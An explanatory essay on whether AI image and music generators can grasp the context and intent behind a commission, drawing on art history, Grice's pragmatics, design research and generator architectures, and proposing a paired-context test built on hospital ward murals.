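# Can AI-generated art match human artists in understanding context and intent?

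## What does an artist have to understand to fulfil a commission?

AI-generated art is work, mostly images and music, that a computer system called a generator makes from a person's text description and sometimes from reference pictures or recordings. Much of the public argument about it is over originality and quality. Someone who pays for a work usually needs it to suit the people who will live with it, and the place and occasion it is for. Human artists work this out from requests that leave most of it unsaid. Whether generators can do the same depends on what an artist has to work out, a question that long predates AI.

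A commission is an agreement in which a client asks someone to make a work for a stated use. The client normally supplies a brief, which describes the work they want and includes any reference material. The context is everything about the client, audience, place, occasion and culture that determines whether a work is fitting. The client's intent is what they want the work to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Aspects of Patronage in Fifteenth- and Sixteenth-Century Venice* (Romano, 2018) starts from the art historian Michael Baxandall's remark that a painting is "the deposit of a social relationship", meaning the one between the person who pays and the person who paints.

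### Three layers of a request

Suppose a hospital asks a painter for a corridor mural, "something bright". The painter needs to know which ward the corridor leads through, because the same request calls for a different mural in a children's ward than in a palliative ward, where staff care for people whose illness they cannot cure, many of them close to death.

| Layer | Children's ward | Palliative ward |
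|---|---|---|
| Stated requirements | A mural, in the corridor, bright | A mural, in the corridor, bright |
| Implied requirements | Strong colour, figures low enough for a small child to see, nothing frightening | Light and warm colour, no slapstick, no boats sailing into the sunset |
| Purpose | To distract and reassure a child on the way to treatment | To make the corridor easier to walk down every day, without forced cheer |

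Stated requirements are those the client puts into words, while implied requirements are left out because a competent artist would infer them from the context. Both are features of the work, whereas the purpose is the effect the work should have on people, and many of the implied requirements follow from it. The example is invented, and the requirements for a real ward could differ from those in the table, since some palliative patients are presumably tired of pastel meadows.

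The hospital's email is enough to show that a grey mural is wrong. A jungle of grinning cartoon animals on the palliative corridor fits every word of the email, and only someone who knows about the ward can see the mistake. A mural can also avoid every mistake of this kind and still do nothing for the people who pass it. That is a failure of purpose, the hardest of the three to catch. The two wards also make a usable test, because the wording stays the same while the right mural differs.

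Clients have long stated very little when commissioning art. In October 1485 the prior of the Spedale degli Innocenti, a foundling hospital in Florence, commissioned an altar panel of the Adoration of the Magi from the painter Domenico Ghirlandaio, under a written contract that SUNY Oneonta has put online. According to *What Did the Renaissance Patron Buy*, the art historian Meyer Schapiro found that the contracts in a published collection of this kind rarely went beyond pigments, sizes and delivery dates, much like an order for bolts of cloth. The subject varied, but the parties specified even that with a standard formula.

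Written commissions included little about what the picture was for, presumably because no prior thought it worth writing down. Nicholas Penny, reviewing Baxandall in the London Review of Books in 1985, repeats Baxandall's account that a religious image in that period had to tell the scriptural story clearly, stir the right feeling about it and fix it in the memory. A painter who missed any of these would have failed badly.

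### Baxandall's charge and brief

In *Patterns of Intention* (1985), a book about how historians can explain why a picture looks the way it does, Baxandall distinguishes an order, which he calls the "Charge", from the problems involved in fulfilling it, which he calls the "Brief". His opening case is Benjamin Baker's railway bridge over the Firth of Forth in Scotland, which opened in 1890. The Charge was the bare command, "Bridge!" Every bridge-builder has had the same Charge, so it explains almost nothing about how a particular bridge looks. The Brief was the set of problems that the particular site and circumstances posed.

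Baker's Brief was long. The bridge had to withstand side winds and leave room for shipping, and the finished structure clears high water by 157 feet. Steel had recently become available in quantity, and its ductility (its ability to stretch before breaking) mattered to the design, as did competition between railway companies. Baker also liked structures whose form expresses their function.

The railway bridge over the Tay at Dundee fell in 1879, a year after its completion, because its design and construction could not resist strong wind, according to *Angus*, a survey of the area's engineering works. The disaster ruined the reputation of its engineer, Thomas Bouch. The Open University's *6.2 Forth Bridge* contrasts the slender old Tay Bridge with Baker's Forth Bridge, which has 58,000 tons of steel in it, and explains the mass by Baker's wish to take no chances. Baker's instructions would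 not have needed to state that his bridge must withstand strong wind.

Baxandall's Brief includes most of the context of a commission, including things the maker knows and the client may not, so it is broader than the document a client hands over. In his terms, the two hospital corridors have the same Charge, "Mural!", but different Briefs. A historian infers the Brief from the finished work, whereas a commissioned artist has to work it out before making anything.

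Not all art is commissioned. In a section headed "Who set Picasso's Brief?", Baxandall answers that Picasso mostly set his own, choosing which problems to work on, though within a market and a culture. Piero della Francesca painted his fifteenth-century *Baptism of Christ* under a contract that would have settled the subject and the altarpiece format and required him to paint it himself, but he still had to infer a great deal. For example, three angels stand oddly prominent at the left of the picture. Baxandall attributes this to the shape of the panel, an explanation Penny finds convincing, while other modern scholars have read hidden symbolism into the angels. Attendant angels were a normal part of the scene, Baxandall explains, but earlier painters had mostly shown it in wide formats with plenty of room, and on a tall panel the angels had to come forward. Piero had to infer this requirement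 from the story and the shape of the panel together, since neither implied it alone.

Penny is much less happy with the chapter on Chardin's *A Lady Taking Tea*, where Baxandall brings in eighteenth-century theories of vision descending from Newton and Locke. He objects that people can debate a theory of sight energetically without it changing how they see or what painters do. His complaint is about historical method, but it also applies to commissions. There are endless facts around any job, and most are irrelevant to it. So an artist can know a lot about hospitals without knowing which three or four facts about this one should change the picture.

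### How clients mean more than they say

None of this explains how a painter gets from "something bright" to the rest. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of that step for ordinary talk. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates". For example, a stranded driver tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open or that it sells petrol, but he takes her to mean both, because her answer would be pointless unless she thought they were at least possible.

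The inference works because both sides assume cooperation. Grice's Cooperative Principle tells speakers to make the contribution that the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage, and he spells it out in maxims under four heads:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
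- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

When someone's words seem to break one of Grice's conversational maxims, the hearer looks for an unstated thought that would make them cooperative after all. Grice formulated the maxims for exchanging information but admitted that this was too narrow, since people also talk to direct what others do, which is the purpose of a client's request.

In Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this and know that they do. The painter working for the palliative ward might reason as follows. The manager has asked for something bright, is trying to be helpful, and thinks those words are enough. Fluorescent parrots could serve no purpose a manager would have in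 a corridor where people are dying, and the manager knows that the painter can see this. So "bright" here must mean the opposite of gloomy. The manager has done nothing to block that reading, so the painter can go ahead on it.

Without knowing which ward it is, the painter can't reason this way, however well they know English. Grice's last condition is the one most likely to fail in practice, because clients often assume that an artist knows things nobody has mentioned.

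A painter working on a commission also has to recognise when a speaker cancels an implicature. If the manager adds "and I do mean loud, the patients chose it", the painter should drop the gentle reading at once. An implicature can also be indeterminate. Several different thoughts, perhaps an open-ended list of them, may each make sense of what someone said, and the speaker then implicates only that one or another of them is true. Two good painters can therefore read the same email differently without either being wrong, so it is sensible to ask the manager what the email meant.

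Grice's theory does not cover every implied requirement, though. For Grice, a speaker implicates something only if they expect the hearer to be able to work it out. A hospital manager who has never considered that a busy pattern could look like insects to a confused patient cannot have meant the painter to avoid one. Avoiding such patterns is still an implied requirement, because a competent muralist would think of it. Grice's remarks on practical cooperation fit this case better. If someone is helping him mend a car and the job needs four screws, he expects them to hand over four, not two or six. To do that, the helper has to understand the job as well as the words.

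### Professionals rewrite the brief

Research on working designers suggests that the account so far is too simple, because it assumes that the client has a fixed want which the artist has to discover. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, gave nine industrial designers with five to twenty years' experience the same written brief, which asked for a concept for a litter disposal system in a new Dutch train. Each designer had two and a half hours and thought aloud on camera. An experimenter had information sheets, such as interviews with the client and a survey of passengers, and handed one over whenever the designer asked about its topic.

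All nine designers interpreted the assignment differently. Some started by deciding whether the needs of the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners came first. After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that fell outside the assignment. He was appalled to learn that the train's toilets were already holes opening onto the track, and he made fixing that a goal too. After some sketching, he asked to confer with the railway about his interpretation. The judges later gave his concept the highest creativity score of the nine.

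Dorst and Cross describe the general pattern as co-evolution, an idea they take from earlier work by Mary Lou Maher and colleagues. A designer explores the problem until part of it becomes clear, uses that part to sketch some of a solution, and then finds that the sketch has changed how they see the problem. The designer redefines the problem, adjusts the sketch, and keeps going until the two match. In the train study, newspapers set off this process. They made up 40 per cent of what was in the bins, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was thinking about recycling. Every designer connected these facts and decided to collect newspapers separately. They all believed the idea was original, though all 21 students in an earlier study with the same assignment had also come up with it.

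Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, used the term "problem framing" for the moment when a problem and a solution come together. In his theory, surprise triggers it. The experienced designers in the train study seemed to compare the new job with a default project they had in mind, looking for whatever did not fit. The students mostly tried to absorb everything. On the hospital job, a muralist might notice that most patients travel the corridor lying on their backs, and propose painting the ceiling. A painted ceiling may well be the best reading of what the hospital wants, even though the hospital didn't ask for one.

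The study observed only nine product designers in a laboratory, and painters may work differently. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found regular episodes of co-evolution in team-based practice, often started by the team leader. However, *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, a literature review, found that researchers use the term for several distinct ideas. Also, not every revision comes from a deeper understanding of the client. The designer whose concept scored best overall first widened his task from a bin to a whole system, then narrowed it again, and dropped one idea for lack of time.

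Experienced professionals with the same brief and access to the same facts still produced concepts of uneven quality. Five design teachers, all practising designers too, rated the concepts out of ten, and the average overall marks ranged from 3.4 to 7.0. The lowest-rated concept had the second-highest mark for creativity. Bouch, also a professional, overlooked the wind. A fair comparison therefore sets AI against competent human work, including its misreadings, rather than a standard of perfection that no human artist meets.

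### Two senses of understanding

People use the word "understand" for two different things. One is functional understanding, the ability to produce fitting work across changing situations, whatever goes on inside the maker. The situations have to change because a painter who gives everyone pastel meadows will satisfy some palliative wards by accident. The other is intention in the full sense, the maker's own mental state of meaning to achieve something with the work. A painter can sincerely intend to comfort dying patients and still fail, for example by painting them a boat leaving harbour, which may remind them of death.

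Baxandall ascribes intention to pictures more than to painters, and uses it to describe how a picture relates to its circumstances. In a passage reprinted in the Open University's *3.3 ‘Intentionality’*, he writes that the intention he cares about is "not an actual, particular psychological state" in the head of Baker or Picasso. So a historian can find purpose in a work without access to anyone's mind. But he also calls intention a general condition of rational human action, and he assumes that people make pictures. The passage gives no grounds for finding intention in a machine's output, or for denying it there.

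Whether AI-generated art can match human artists in understanding therefore depends on which sense of understanding is meant. Functional understanding is a matter of degree and can vary with the kind of job, and people who know the ward can judge it by looking at the work. Successful murals alone can't settle the question of intention in the full sense, because the dispute is about whether any intention lies behind them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a commission needs such intention at all. A hospital may care only about functional understanding, while a family that has walked past the mural every day for a month may also care about intention once they learn how it was made.

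## How do image and music generators turn a brief into a work?

Suppose the hospital manager types "a bright mural for our hospital corridor" into an image generator instead of emailing a painter. Those words and any attached pictures are the prompt. A painter could visit the corridor or ring the ward, but a generator has only the prompt, what it learned in training and, in newer systems, the results of a web search. It can tailor the mural to a palliative ward rather than a children's ward only if those sources show which kind of ward the corridor serves.

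Developers keep some details of how their generators work secret. When OpenAI released Images 2.0 in spring 2026, it called the model "GPT for images" and declined to say which of the known designs it used, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Those designs are well documented, and the older ones are the easiest to follow because each component does one job.

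### From words to numbers

The first component, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Tokens with similar uses get similar embeddings. Neighbouring words also affect the numbers, so "bright" has a different embedding in "bright mural" than in "bright pupil". The embeddings then steer a second network as it makes the picture, a process engineers call conditioning. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes this as the common design of modern systems.

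This first step can cut off part of the brief. The original Stable Diffusion models of 2022 used an encoder called CLIP that accepted at most 77 tokens, so it dropped everything after the opening sentences of a two-page brief. Later encoders accept far more text.

CLIP's training also limits what it captures from a brief. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online, rewarding it for matching each picture with its own text. An encoder trained this way learns to separate "palliative ward" from "children's ward" to the extent that pictures labelled with those words look different. Facts about a ward that never appear in photographs have little influence on the numbers it produces.

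### From noise to a picture

Many image generators use diffusion. In training, engineers add random noise to a picture and give the network the noisy version along with the embedded caption. The network predicts the added noise, and training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise. Once trained, the system can start from pure noise and subtract a little of the predicted noise at a time until a picture is left. Most systems run this process on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

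Other designs include autoregressive and rectified-flow models. Autoregressive models produce a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, predicting each one from those before it, much as a language model produces text. Rectified-flow models learn a straighter path from noise to picture, which can take fewer steps. In all these designs, the prompt guides the output through its embeddings.

A diffusion network left to itself follows the prompt rather loosely. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans published the usual remedy, classifier-free guidance, in 2022. During training, engineers blank out some of the captions, so that the same network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one. When it generates, the system makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

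guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *w* × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

The unconditional prediction is made without the prompt, the conditional one is made with it, and the maker or user sets the number *w*. At *w* = 1 the result is the conditional prediction, and higher values push it further toward the prompt. A real system does this for thousands of numbers at once, but the table follows only one, with invented values and the same starting noise each time.

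| Prompt | Unconditional | Conditional | Guided, *w* = 1 | Guided, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright mural, hospital corridor | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| The same, plus "palliative ward" | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| The same, if "palliative" has no effect on the network | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

In the first row, the guided value at *w* = 3 is 0.20 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.10. Adding the ward to the prompt changes the conditional prediction by 0.02 and the guided value by 0.06. Guidance always multiplies the gap between two prompts' conditional predictions by exactly *w*, because the unconditional prediction cancels out when one guided value is subtracted from the other. If the extra words don't change the network's prediction, the gap is zero at any *w*.

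Turning up guidance makes a picture more closely follow what the network extracted from the prompt, but it can't add a distinction the network didn't learn in training. High values also reduce variety and tend to produce garish colour, which would be wrong for a "bright" mural in a palliative ward.

Stated requirements can also get lost here. Abdoli and colleagues point out that none of these designs has a place to store a rule such as "exactly four objects". Every such rule has to emerge from a learned, continuous mapping between text and pixels. They say this is why counting and lettering remain hard, but they give this explanation as background and don't test it.

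The researchers' own example only partly fits their account, which implies that the lettering should have been hard and the overall shape easy. They asked four commercial systems for a car-shaped mailbox with the address "1118 PRINTERY RD." All four wrote the address correctly, but two of them, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0, drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels.

### What captions leave out

A network trained on pictures and captions learns what the captions mention. A photograph of a finished mural might have the caption "Colourful jungle mural in hospital corridor". The caption probably wouldn't mention that the ward sister had snakes removed from the design, or that the first design upset a patient. The training score depends on the picture, the caption and the noise, so a person's reason for wanting the picture affects the score only if the caption includes it.

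Developers have improved the captions that image generators learn from. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), the paper behind the generator DALL-E 3, James Betker and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that captions scraped from the web tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the positions of objects and many other details. They trained a second model to write long descriptions and used these for 95 per cent of the training captions, which helped the generator follow detailed prompts. But a captioning model works only from the finished picture, so it can describe the jungle in detail without recording why the hospital wanted one.

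A work's purpose can shape a generator's output when that purpose has a name and a recognisable look. Wedding invitations, get-well cards and children's book covers all appear online under those names, so a generator can learn how they look without information about what they are for. That is enough for many jobs, because most clients who ask for a wedding invitation want something that looks like one.

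Generators have trouble when the right work differs from the usual one. If most hospital murals online come from children's wards, as seems likely, then the prompt "hospital mural" will tend to produce cartoon animals, whichever ward the manager has in mind.

Later training may correct some of this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists its training data as public internet data, material from partners, and information provided by users, human trainers and researchers. People who rate pictures can teach a model which ones look appropriate. But a rater who sees only the prompt and the mural has no more information about the ward than the generator had.

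### A language model rewrites the request

The larger change came when developers began passing the prompt through a language model before the image model. Language models are trained on text about hospices, bereavement and interior design, including the reasons people give for their choices, which captions mostly lack. In DALL-E 3, the language model expanded the user's prompt before passing it to the image model. Customers who used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's cloud service couldn't turn this off, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, and the same request could produce a different rewrite each time.

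OpenAI's image tool still uses one model to revise the prompt and another to draw the image. According to its documentation, *Image generation*, a general language model such as GPT-5.5 revises the prompt automatically, and a separate GPT Image model draws the image. In the documentation's example, a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm and heartwarming.

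The original request doesn't make clear whether the cat or the otter has the scarf, and the language model's rewrite resolves this without checking with the user. The rewrite also adds a mood that the user never mentioned. This is a sensible default, since most people who want a cat hugging an otter probably want it to be heartwarming.

A painter who knows the ward can work out what "bright" means there, but a language model that doesn't know it assumes the usual meaning. For the hospital it might write "vivid colours, smiling animals, joyful atmosphere", which is reasonable for hospital murals in general but wrong for this corridor.

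The same language model has much more information to work with when the brief mentions the palliative ward. It can turn "palliative" into early light, a meadow and an empty bench, all of which appear in the image model's training captions. Rewriting a brief can therefore translate its purpose into visible features, which is a large part of what a commissioned artist does.

Prohibitions need extra care when a brief is rewritten as a prompt. Captions seldom list what a picture doesn't contain, and Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the documentation for its image models, advises users to describe the scene they want positively instead of writing "no cars". A rewriter that passes on "no boats sailing into the sunset" may therefore do worse than one that describes a field at mid-morning.

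### Generators that reason, search and look

Other makers have merged the two models. Google describes Nano Banana as the image generation built into Gemini, its multimodal language model, which handles text and pictures in one system. Abdoli and colleagues describe Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 as a single autoregressive model that likewise combines understanding and generation. With this design, the image need not depend on one rewritten paragraph, because the network can use everything it has computed from the conversation. In principle this removes a bottleneck, but it also makes errors harder to trace, since a developer can read a rewritten prompt but not a network's internal numbers.

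Current systems can also reason about a prompt before producing the final image. Google's main model in late 2026, Nano Banana 2.1, reasons in text about complex prompts and generates up to two interim images to test "composition and logic". Developers can choose how much of this reasoning they pay for. OpenAI introduced a thinking mode with web search in Images 2.0, but only for paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. The same prompt can therefore get more or less reasoning depending on the user's subscription.

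A search can add facts that the prompt leaves out. One of Google's example prompts is for a five-day weather chart for San Francisco with a picture of what to wear each day. The system has to look up the forecast and then infer the clothing from it. Some facts don't need a search. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* gives the prompt "Create a realistic outdoor crowd scene in Bethel, New York on August 16, 1969" and requires only that clothing, staging and surroundings fit the period. The prompt doesn't mention the Woodstock festival, which was under way there on that date. A system that draws the festival has inferred that requirement from the place and date, though OpenAI still tells users to check the historical details.

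Woodstock is famous, however. If the hospital has a web page, a search might show that the corridor leads to the palliative ward, but it won't show that the patients' families wait there at night.

Information can also reach the language model without reaching the image generator. According to Google's documentation, the system can find pictures through ordinary web search, but it doesn't pass them to the image generator unless a developer separately turns on image search. Without that setting, the system could read that the hospital has a distinctive clock tower, find a photograph of it, and still draw a different tower.

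Reference pictures partly solve this problem. Nano Banana 2.1 accepts up to 14, including up to ten of objects and up to four of characters that should stay recognisable. It also accepts video, from which it extracts themes and key events, but not audio. OpenAI's Images 2.5, released in September 2026, works from reference photographs, and its Sketch feature lets users draw a rough layout.

Photographs of the corridor would show its width, light and floor colour, details the manager would probably never write down. The system would still have to infer what each picture is for. A photograph of an old mural, for example, could be a model to follow or the thing to replace. OpenAI advises users to number their reference images and give each one a role.

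Both makers also tell users to explain what the image is for. Google advises them to "Provide context and intent", because asking for a logo for "a high-end, minimalist skincare brand" gives better results than just asking for a logo. OpenAI's guide suggests writing the prompt for a teaching diagram like an instructional design brief, with an audience and a lesson objective. This advice implies that describing the purpose affects the picture, and that the systems can't be relied on to infer the purpose themselves.

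OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that the model now handles "complex creative briefs" more dependably, meaning that it is more likely to keep the user's stated visual direction, composition and details as the instructions get longer. This is a modest claim, and the announcement supports it only with demonstrations and customers' praise.

OpenAI released the newest version, described in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), on 4 November, with faster generation, more precise editing and animated pictures. By then, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools.

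Systems also check their own work, but only against particular standards. Google's system makes interim images to test composition and logic. OpenAI's system card describes a monitor that examines prompts, input pictures and the finished image, and blocks whatever breaks OpenAI's content policies. A well-composed picture of a jungle full of grinning animals would pass both kinds of check, even though it is unsuitable for a palliative ward.

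### How music generators work

Music generators face the same problem with a different kind of training data. MusicLM, an influential early design that Andrea Agostinelli and colleagues at Google published in 2023, relies on a joint embedding from a pair of encoders called MuLan. One encoder takes text and the other takes audio, and engineers train them together so that "slow string quartet" and a recording of a slow string quartet get similar numbers.

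This let the team train MusicLM on 280,000 hours of recordings without captions, which helped because captioned music is scarce. They conditioned the model on each recording's own audio embedding. When a user types a description, the system uses the text embedding in place of the audio embedding.

MusicLM then works in stages:

1. It predicts coarse tokens, 25 for each second of music, which carry melody, rhythm and longer structure.
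2. From these it predicts fine tokens, 600 a second, which carry the detail of the sound.
3. A decoder turns the fine tokens into audio.

Because of this shortcut, a description affects the music only through its position among possible sounds, so two descriptions that land in the same place produce the same kind of piece. "For the funeral of a man who hated solemn music" will probably land near descriptions of other funerals. The MusicLM team reported that the system also misunderstood negations and didn't keep to the order of events in a description, weaknesses it inherited from MuLan. A request for a piece with no trumpets that starts quietly and swells as the coffin leaves would run into both problems.

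Music data may be richer than image captions in one respect. MuLan learned partly from playlist titles and listeners' comments, and people often name playlists after what they use them for, such as studying or a wedding dinner. A model can therefore learn to associate a sound with an occasion, though again it learns the usual sound for that occasion.

Diffusion works for music too. Stable Audio, which Zach Evans and colleagues at Stability AI described in a 2024 paper, removes noise from a compressed version of the audio, conditioned on a text embedding. It is also conditioned on two numbers, the point where the piece starts and its total length in seconds. Length matters for a wedding processional, for example, which has to last until the bride reaches the front.

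The vocals MusicLM generated had no intelligible words. Suno and Udio, two commercial services, made complete songs with lyrics commonplace from 2024, but they have published little about their designs. A Suno user can write a short description and have a language model write the lyrics, or enter the lyrics and style separately. Labels such as "verse" and "chorus" in the lyrics guide the song's structure.

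Separate boxes for lyrics and style give users a lot of control, but neither suits background information well. If the user puts the dead man's dislike of solemnity in the lyrics box, the song will mention it. In the style box, it competes with words about tempo and instruments. A language model that reads the whole story first could turn it into suitable lyrics and style instructions, as prompt rewriting does for images.

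The systems differ in what else they accept:

| System | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 (images) | Text, up to 14 pictures, video |
| Images 2.5 (images) | Text, reference pictures, a sketch |
| MusicLM, 2023 | Text, a hummed or whistled melody |
| Stable Audio, 2024 | Text, a length in seconds |
| Suno, as of 2025 | Text, lyrics, uploaded audio |
| Google's Lyria 3, as of February 2026 | Text, a photograph, video |

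All four music systems accept a text description of the occasion, but tests are needed to show how well the music fits it. Video input helps most with film and advertising, where the music has to suit particular images. None of the systems takes a written score as a standard input, so a choir director who wants an accompaniment to an existing hymn has to record it first, by singing or playing it, and only some of the systems can use the recording.

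### Where context gets lost

Much of the context never reaches the system. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test prompts from the Chinese company Tencent, is meant to mirror how people use image generators. Half of the English prompts in its general-purpose part have 27 words or fewer, and about 60 per cent name no style. Most of its 16 categories sort the prompts by what the picture shows, such as portraits, animals or food. These prompts aren't commissions, and a paying client may well write more. But 27 words leave little room to describe a ward, its patients and their families, and the system can't work out facts that only the manager knows.

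The software around the model can also fail to pass on context the user has already supplied. OpenAI offers developers one route that sends a single prompt to the image model and another that keeps the conversation and its pictures available. On the first route, the model doesn't receive a remark the user made about the ward ten minutes earlier unless the developer's software sends it again.

Important context can also be lost when the language model rewrites the brief. The model may reduce three paragraphs about the palliative ward to "a bright, calming mural", or bury the one important fact under details it adds. Developers using OpenAI's tool can easily detect this loss by reading the revised prompt. If the prompt omits the ward and the picture is wrong, the drawing model probably didn't cause the error.

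Context that the language model has can also be missing from the picture or music. A system might state in its reasoning that boats can suggest death to dying patients, and still draw a small sail on the horizon because the lakes in its training pictures often have one. Later edits can also bring back a problem that an earlier version had solved. OpenAI says Images 2.5 handles long series of edits better than its predecessor, but warns in its guide that repeated edits can change details the user meant to keep, and recommends restating those details each time.

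A client who gets the wrong mural can partly trace the fault by asking the language model to describe in words what the corridor needs. If the description is wrong even though the prompt names the ward, the system failed to infer the implied requirements. If the description is right but the mural still has a boat in it, the system failed when turning the words into a picture, and a longer explanation of palliative care is unlikely to fix that.

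## How can one test whether a system has understood a commission?

A system can produce one suitable mural by luck, so a good test has to show whether it worked out what the client wanted. This is easier to test with a precise account of what working that out involves.

### Reading a brief as inference

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's account of implied meaning into an equation, the core of what psychologists now call the rational speech act model. For a commission, a simple version is:

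P(intent | words, context) ∝ P(words | intent) × P(intent | context)

The left side is the probability that the client wants a particular thing, given their words and situation. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that a client who wanted that thing would use those words. The second, the prior, is the probability that a client in that situation would want it, before they have said anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the artist multiplies the two factors for every possible intent, then scales the results to add up to 1.

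Frank and Goodman assume that speakers choose informative words. Suppose someone looking at a blue square, a blue circle and a green square says "blue". A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so "blue" is slightly more likely to mean the blue square. In their model, the probability that a speaker picks a true word is proportional to one divided by the number of objects it fits. The probability of saying "blue" is therefore 1/2 if the speaker means the blue square and 1/3 if they mean the blue circle. If both were equally likely beforehand, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 60 per cent.

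In the test, 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use. A second group heard that the speaker had used an unknown word and bet on the object, which measured the prior. A third group, of 263, bet on the object after hearing a familiar word. The second group's bets barely correlated with the third's (r = 0.19). The model's predictions, which combined the prior with the likelihood, correlated almost perfectly with the third group's bets (r = 0.99). Without the easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation was still 0.87.

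Critics say the model overestimates how rational speakers are, as *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes. A hospital manager writing a quick email probably chooses words less carefully than someone playing a betting game. But the mural example needs only a rough version of the model. Suppose a hospital could want only cheerful cartoons or a calm, light landscape. Using numbers invented for illustration, say a client who wants the cartoons would use the word "bright" with probability 0.6, and a client who wants the landscape would use it with probability 0.3.

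| | Children's ward | Palliative ward |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for cartoons | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Prior for a landscape | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cartoons: likelihood × prior | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Landscape: likelihood × prior | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Probability of cartoons | 0.42 / 0.51 ≈ 0.82 | 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 0.18 |

The word "bright" favours cartoons by two to one on both wards. On the palliative ward, the prior favours the other mural by nine to one, which outweighs this evidence. An artist who didn't know the ward, and thought both murals equally likely beforehand, would give cartoons a probability of 0.67 in either corridor.

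So the two murals differ only because of the prior, which the model doesn't explain. Frank and Goodman had no formula for it and measured it by asking people. A muralist gets it by spending time in hospitals. Testing understanding therefore largely means testing whether a system has sensible expectations about different clients and uses them.

The equation also assumes that the client already wants something definite. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAIA* that clients often don't. One participant in their study wanted a laid-off truck driver shown as "a ghost in his own machine" but gave no medium, scale or palette. Their system, which interviews clients before any artist is involved, labels each aspect of a brief as unaddressed, inferred, explicit or left to the artist's discretion. Testers could use the last label to avoid marking an artist wrong about, say, a palette the client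 has no view on.

### How people draw for a situation

Simple drawings are better suited to experiments than murals, because it is obvious whether the drawing served its purpose. In *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication*, Fan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) paired 192 people online. Both partners saw the same four objects in different positions, and one partner, the sketcher, had to draw a target object so that the other could pick it out. The study used 32 objects in total, eight each of birds, cars, chairs and dogs.

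In "close" rounds all four objects were of one kind, and in "far" rounds they were of four different kinds. A basset hound might be the target among other dogs for one pair, and among a bird, a car and a chair for another. Afterwards, 112 other people saw the sketches without the original groups of four and tried to match each sketch to an object from the full set of 32.

| | Close rounds | Far rounds |
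|---|---|---|
| Average drawing time | 30.3 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Share of canvas inked | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Partner picked the right object | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Outsiders picked it from all 32 | 54.2% | 37.5% |

People drew less when a simpler sketch was enough. The far sketches were worse likenesses, and outsiders had more trouble with them, but the partners who knew the situation almost never got them wrong, though their task was also easier. An assessor who judged the sketches by likeness alone would have given lower marks to the ones that worked best.

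Fan and colleagues then built a computer model that chose among the human sketches. It weighed how much a sketch resembled the target, how well it distinguished the target from the other three objects, and how long it took to draw. A second version ignored the other three objects. Both versions were good at choosing a sketch of the right object, ranking it on average between first and second out of 64 options. But the version without context preferred the sketch suited to the round only about half the time, no better than chance, while the full model did so on roughly 57 to 62 per cent of trials.

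That isn't a huge margin, but a test that checked only for the right dog would hardly have distinguished the two models. Most tests of generators check for something similar.

### The paired-context test

The better test uses the two wards. The system makes a mural from the request "something bright" and a file of facts about one ward. It then starts afresh and makes another from the same request and a file about the other ward. It passes only if each mural suits its ward.

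Suppose the system ignores the files and always paints cartoons. Cartoons suit the children's ward but not the palliative ward, so the system scores 50 per cent on single murals and zero on pairs, where both murals must be right. The 50 per cent could be mistaken for partial understanding, even though the system has understood nothing about either ward.

Generators are partly random, so a system that ignores the files can still get both murals right by luck. Suppose it paints cartoons with probability *q* and a landscape otherwise. Its average score on single murals is (*q* + 1 − *q*) / 2, which is one half whatever *q* is. Its chance of getting both right is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most a quarter, so a pair score of 25 per cent is no evidence of understanding. Adding a third ward that needs a third kind of mural would reduce the highest possible chance of getting them all right by luck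 to 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent.

The test works only if the pairs are well made:

- The files have to contain facts and no instructions. "Many patients here are in their last weeks" is context, but "keep it calm" is a stated requirement.
- No single mural should suit both wards. A pale meadow with a rabbit in it might scrape through in both.
- Competent muralists should pass when they work from the same files. If their murals don't differ either, the pair is faulty.
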